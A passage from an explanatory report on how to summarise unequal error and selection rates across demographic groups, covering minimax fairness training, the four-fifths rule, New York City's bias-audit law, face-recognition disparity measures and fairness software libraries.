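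| The same, equalised afterwards | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

The constrained and equalised model has almost the same largest difference as the minimax model, but its worst group's accuracy is 21 points lower. Reporting only this difference would make the two models look equally good. Equalising the minimax model narrowed the difference by nearly 6 points, but it did so by levelling down. The worst group's accuracy stayed about the same, and average accuracy fell by 4 points.

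Sampling the groups equally, a simpler correction than minimax training, achieves much of the same gain over ordinary training. Deaths are relatively rare in the data, and because the groups are defined partly by outcome, the ordinary model's worst-group accuracy of 19% means that it missed about four in five deaths in one group. Equal sampling raised the worst-group accuracy to 66.8%, and minimax training added about 6 points. The improvement came with more false alarms among survivors.

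On the Adult data, with four groups defined by gender and ethnicity, the choice of method hardly affected the worst group's accuracy. It was between 80.0% and 81.0% for all nine methods, and the differences were within the variation between random splits of the data.

More recent tests with several attributes use other summaries. In 2025, Jiang and Dobriban reported max–min differences for five groups. In 2026, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* reported the average significant excess for up to 285 groups. Neither summary gives the worst group's own rate, so these results can't be compared with those of the minimax studies. Changing the summary can also change which method looks fairest, as in Monnier and colleagues' comparison of seven models.

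### When the worst group is hard to predict

Minimax training assumes that changing the model can reduce a group's high error rate. Martinez and colleagues show that, for two standard loss functions, a group's expected loss has two parts. One is the lowest loss that any model could achieve for the group with the available features. The other, which is the only part that training can reduce, depends on how far the shared model is from the group's own best model.

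If one group's outcomes are inherently noisy, minimax training will raise error a lot in other groups to lower it slightly in that one. Suppose a new model reduces the error rate for group E from 0.31 to 0.30 and raises it for group A from 0.10 to 0.20. This counts as an improvement under the minimax criterion, although it means one fewer mistake in E and 500 more in A. Better features for E might help far more than any change in the weights.

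The group with the highest error may also not be the one people worry about. On Adult, accuracy was about 92% for women and 81% for men, so minimax training on accuracy concentrates on men. Yet an ordinary classifier on the same data predicts a high income much less often for women. Martinez and colleagues also assume that the labels are trustworthy. If past discrimination distorted the labels, a model can be accurate for a group and still treat it unfairly.

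Chance errors cause a similar problem. In the earlier example of 100 equally accurate groups, minimax training would give extra weight to whichever groups happened to have the most errors in the sample. Diana and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between error in training and error on new data, which depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. In their successful test on over 50,000 internet connections, the highest group error was 0.0022 in training and 0.0029 on new data, but the two figures came from different groups.

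One response to unequal difficulty is to compare each group with its own best possible result. Let R(f) be a group's average loss under model f, and let f* be the best model for that group alone. The group's regret is R(f) − R(f*), and minimax regret training makes the largest regret as small as possible. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, argue that this is still unfair when some groups have much more to gain than others. They propose

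relative improvement = [R(f₀) − R(f)] / [R(f₀) − R(f*)],

where f₀ is a simple baseline, such as predicting the mean income for everyone. A value of 100% means that the group gets its best possible model, and a negative value means that it would be better off with the baseline. Training then maximises the lowest relative improvement of any group.

Their main example predicts the incomes of workers in North Dakota from age alone. Age is about ten times as useful for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret gives non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%. In units of the white workers' possible gain, the regrets are about 10 × 0.18 = 1.8 for non-white workers and 1 × 1.74 = 1.74 for white workers, so minimax regret treats the two groups almost equally by that standard. Maximising the lowest relative improvement gives both groups 57% of their possible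 improvement.

If the baseline is among the models the developer can choose, this method never leaves a group worse off than the baseline. But compared with minimax regret, it leaves white workers 1.31 better off and non-white workers 2.5 worse off, in the same units. Which method is fairer depends on whether one cares about the share of the possible improvement each group gets or the amount.

Han and colleagues checked how often groups differ in this way across 400 combinations of a US state, a single feature and a division by race or sex. In 73% of the combinations, one group's possible improvement was more than 1.25 times the other's, and in 26% it was more than double. Using one feature at a time probably exaggerates the conflict between groups. Martinez and colleagues show that the conflict disappears if group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what the features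 provide.

The new measure is also hard to estimate for a group with little to gain, because its denominator is then close to zero. Han and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in inverse proportion to the smallest improvement available to any group. A small group whose outcomes are nearly unpredictable can therefore still distort the training.

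## Which summaries do laws, standards and software use?

American employment regulators have used a much simpler worst-group measure since 1978, when four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The measure divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and a higher ratio generally does not.

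If the lender were hiring people instead of lending to them, the reference would be group D.

| Group | Applicants | Selection rate | Ratio to D's rate | Below 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.95 | no |
| B | 3,000 | 0.52 | 0.95 | no |
| C | 1,500 | 0.40 | 0.73 | yes |
| D | 400 | 0.55 | 1.00 | |
| E | 100 | 0.20 | 0.36 | yes |

D has only 4% of the applicants, but every other group is compared with its rate. C and E would also fail against A's rate, so the choice of reference doesn't change the result here. If C's selection rate were 0.42, however, C would pass against A or B, with a ratio of 0.81, but fail against D, with a ratio of 0.76. The standard error of D's rate is 2.5 percentage points, about as large as D's lead over A and B.

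*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* criticises the rule for lacking a statistical basis and says it can miss disparities or flag ones that don't exist. If two groups of 5,000 have selection rates of 0.50 and 0.41, the ratio is 0.82, which passes, although the gap is about nine standard errors. If two groups of 20 have the same true rate of 0.50, chance alone will push the ratio below 0.80 about 46% of the time.

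Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still be adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not be if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The lender's pilot, with ten members of E, could fall under the second exception. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at the results of the same procedure elsewhere. They may also infer adverse impact when an employer has kept no records and employs fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest.

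Two other features limit what the rule can detect. The agencies normally look at the whole selection process first, and if it shows no adverse impact, they don't usually examine its parts. A screening model that rejects too many people from one group can therefore go unexamined if later interviews even out the overall selection rates. The rule also applies to "any race, sex, or ethnic group" and does not mention combinations of these groups. The classifier in the gerrymandering example, which accepts only black men and white women, would have a selection-rate ratio of 1 for both race and sex.

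### The rule's uncertain legal status

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. Title VII is the main American law against employment discrimination. The Office argues that holding employers liable for unequal results, without regard to their likely intent, pushes them to make decisions based on race to avoid such results. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it than others. In the Office's view, a disparity should matter only as evidence that discrimination was probably intentional, and the plaintiff must show that the specific practice caused the disparity.

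This argument concerns what a ratio may be used to prove, not how it is calculated, and it would apply equally to a maximum deviation or any other summary of unequal outcomes. The DOJ opinion does not amend Title VII or end claims by private plaintiffs or under state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026).

The Guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the Guidelines, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that the EEOC says its decision would not affect how other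 agencies use the Guidelines.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies the same ratio to automated hiring tools. Employers there may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The audit must give impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by their combinations. The law firm Paul Hastings describes an impact ratio as a category's rate divided by the highest category's rate. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, that makes 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios.

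The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.36 can publish that result and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The resulting impact ratio can differ a lot from the ratio of actual selection rates. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped score distributions whose means differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. About 55% of one group and 45% of the other score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.82. An employer that interviews only the top 5% would interview 6.3% of the first group and 3.7% of the second, a ratio of about 0.6.

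The final rules let the auditor leave out any category with less than 2% of the data, according to the notice of adoption from the city's consumer protection department (NYC DCWP, 2023). Group E has 1% of the lender's applicants, and leaving it out would raise the lowest ratio in the audit from 0.36 to 0.73. The summary must still give E's number of applicants and selection rate, along with the auditor's reason for the exclusion, according to the National Law Review. A reader could therefore calculate E's ratio from the summary, but it would not appear in the column of ratios.

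A category's share of the data is a poor guide to whether its rate is reliable. In an audit of a million people, a category that makes up 1.9% has 19,000 members, and the standard error of its rate is at most 0.4 percentage points, yet the auditor is allowed to exclude it. In an audit of 200 people, a category with six members makes up 3%, and the auditor has to include it. Pooling data from several employers, which the law allows, adds members to a small category but need not raise its share. A minimum count, such as the ten members that Guy and colleagues recommend for their calibration measure, deals with noise more directly.

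Lum and colleagues warn that removing small groups from the analysis, as any such cut-off does, can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. In the Adult data, many groups defined by race and ten-year age band contain only one person, so any minimum count above one would remove them all.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Employers have wide discretion over whether their tools fall under the law, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

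At least one impact ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by combinations of race and sex, and none from comparisons by sex alone. This supports the decision to require combinations, although smaller categories also produce more extreme ratios by chance.

An earlier study by Wright and colleagues seems much more reassuring. It covered 13 reports, and 96% of their 386 impact ratios were above 0.80. The two findings are compatible because one is a share of ratios and the other is a share of audits. If each of the 23 ratios in an audit had a 4% chance of falling below 0.80, independently of the others, 61% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. This is only a rough guide, because the ratios in a real audit are related. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that nearly all its ratios are above 0.80 even if most of its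 audits contain at least one that is lower.

The 2% option left some groups without ratios. Gerchick and colleagues report that auditors frequently gave none for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, or for American Indians and Alaska Natives. They also found that 54% of the audits had a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the reference is the highest rate. Auditors disagreed about which categories could serve as the reference. For example, if an auditor listed D but did not allow it to be the reference, D's ratio would be 0.55 ÷ 0.52 = 1.06.

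Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assigning all x unknown applicants to one group at a time:

selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x).

Suppose the lender had another 200 applicants whose group was unknown. If all of them belonged to E, its selection rate could be anywhere from 20/300, if all were rejected, to 220/300, if all were selected. Its ratio to D's rate could then be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.33, while A's ratio could only be between 0.91 and 0.98. In the published audits, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80 under this extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28% under the assumption that unknown applicants were distributed among groups like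 known ones. The second assumption is more plausible, but applicants who decline to state their race may well differ from those who state it.

Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports did so. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. The ratios in such an audit reflect only chance, and would approach 1 in a large enough sample no matter how the tool treats people. Even when audits used historical data, pooling it across employers often made it impossible to tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit.

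### Reviews of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives the details. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts such bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample.

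The city had checked 32 companies with published audits and found minimal non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Most of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the responsible department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

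The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review the audits more closely and check that employers renew them each year. It declined to search systematically for violations that nobody had complained about, even though applicants rarely know that a tool was involved, let alone whether its audit used the right reference group.

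### Ratios and Gini indices in face recognition

Biometric testing has its own summaries. NIST's 2022 report on summarising demographic differentials and the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 cover ratios of the worst group's error rate to the best group's or to the geometric mean across groups. They also cover indices based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

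False matches are so rare that ratios are easier to read than differences, as the NIST table showed earlier. Suppose an algorithm's false match rates for five groups are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 32 in 100,000. The max–min difference is 0.00031, which is within even a strict tolerance of 0.001. But a person in the last group is 32 times as likely to be mistaken for someone else as a person in the first, and these errors affect many people in a system that makes millions of comparisons.

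The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five rates, about 4.6 in 100,000. The Gini coefficient, corrected for the number of groups, is the average gap between the rates of two different groups divided by twice the mean rate. It is 0 when all rates are equal and 1 when one group has all the errors. The last column of the table shows what happens if the algorithm improves only for the best-served group.

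| Measure | Original rates | Best group's rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| Worst ÷ best | 32 | 64 |
| Worst ÷ geometric mean | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Worst ÷ arithmetic mean | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.72 | 0.74 |

If the lowest error rate halves and the others stay the same, the ratio of the worst rate to the best doubles, although no group is worse off. This ratio depends heavily on the lowest rate, which is also the hardest to estimate because it is based on the fewest errors. Dividing the worst rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates reduces this effect. With 50 groups, as in NIST's public table, halving the lowest rate would raise that measure by only about 1.4%.

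The first two measures are closely related to summaries used for selection rates. On a logarithmic scale, worst ÷ best is the max–min difference, and worst ÷ geometric mean is the distance of the worst group from the unweighted mean. The arithmetic mean is less suitable as a reference because the worst group raises it. In the example, one group accounts for 32 of the 47 errors that make up the mean.

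The Gini coefficient uses every group, so, like other averages, it can stay low when one group among many has a much higher error rate. If 49 groups have a rate of 1 in 100,000 and one has a rate of 10 in 100,000, the coefficient is only 0.15, while worst ÷ geometric mean is 9.5. GARBE is a weighted sum of two Gini coefficients, one for false matches and one for missed matches. The weight has to reflect how harmful each error is. A missed match may only mean a second attempt at unlocking a phone, while a false match in a police search can lead to a wrongful arrest.

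A group with no errors breaks the ratios. If the best group had no false matches in 100,000 comparisons, worst ÷ best would be infinite, and so would worst ÷ geometric mean, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. The Gini coefficient and the ratio to the arithmetic mean stay finite. An evaluator who wants to keep the ratios has several options:

- Adding half an error to the empty count gives a rate of 0.5 in 100,000 and a ratio of 64. With only 10,000 comparisons, the same half error would give a rate of 5 in 100,000 and a ratio of 6.4, so the answer depends on the size of the test.
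- The "rule of three" gives an upper limit instead. After no errors in n independent comparisons, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here that is 3 in 100,000, so the evaluator can report a ratio of at least about 11, if the worst group's rate is well established.
- Merging neighbouring age bands or regions adds errors to the count, but it also hides differences between the groups merged.

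Of these, reporting the lower limit seems the most honest because it does not require an invented value for the missing rate. But comparisons that reuse the same photographs are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger than the rule implies.

### What fairness software reports

A developer with no law or standard to follow will often report whatever the software prints. In 2022, Lum and colleagues found that most tools could compare only two groups. Google's Fairness Indicators accepted many groups, but users had to judge the disparity themselves from charts and tables.

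For the lender, Fairlearn's default difference is 0.35, and its ratio function returns 0.36, the lowest figure in the four-fifths table. The option to compare groups with the overall rate gives a difference of 0.30. None of these results shows which group is behind the disparity, but the library's table of group rates does.

Fairlearn offered no intervals for these summaries in 2022, but it has since added an optional bootstrap. The bootstrap is useful when one large gap clearly exceeds the noise, as with the full sample of the lender's applicants. It can mislead when there are many small groups, as it does for the variance. In the earlier example of 100 equally accurate groups of 50, the bootstrap values of the max–min difference would centre on roughly 0.4, and the interval would lie well above the true value of zero.

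AI Fairness 360, a library originally from IBM, has users divide people into a "privileged" and an "unprivileged" set for most of its group measures. The user's choice then largely determines the result:

| Unprivileged set | Privileged set | Selection rates | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D and E | A and B | 0.42 and 0.52 | −0.10 | 0.81 |
| E | everyone else | 0.20 and 0.503 | −0.303 | 0.40 |

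The first division passes the four-fifths test, although two of the five groups fail it when tested separately. D's high rate and C's size hide the result for E. For many groups at once, the library offers a between-group generalised entropy index. This index uses the individual benefits that Speicher and colleagues define, which depend on the true labels, so it does not summarise selection rates. The library does not provide an interval for it.

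LinkedIn's LiFT, which runs on very large datasets, also summarises disparities across many groups with inequality indices from economics. Lum and colleagues found that it gave no measure of uncertainty for these indices. It does include a permutation test, which shuffles group labels to judge whether a difference in performance between two groups could be due to chance. A developer who tests every pair of groups would still have to correct for multiple testing, since five groups make ten pairs and the 2,592 groups of the European audit make about 3.4 million.
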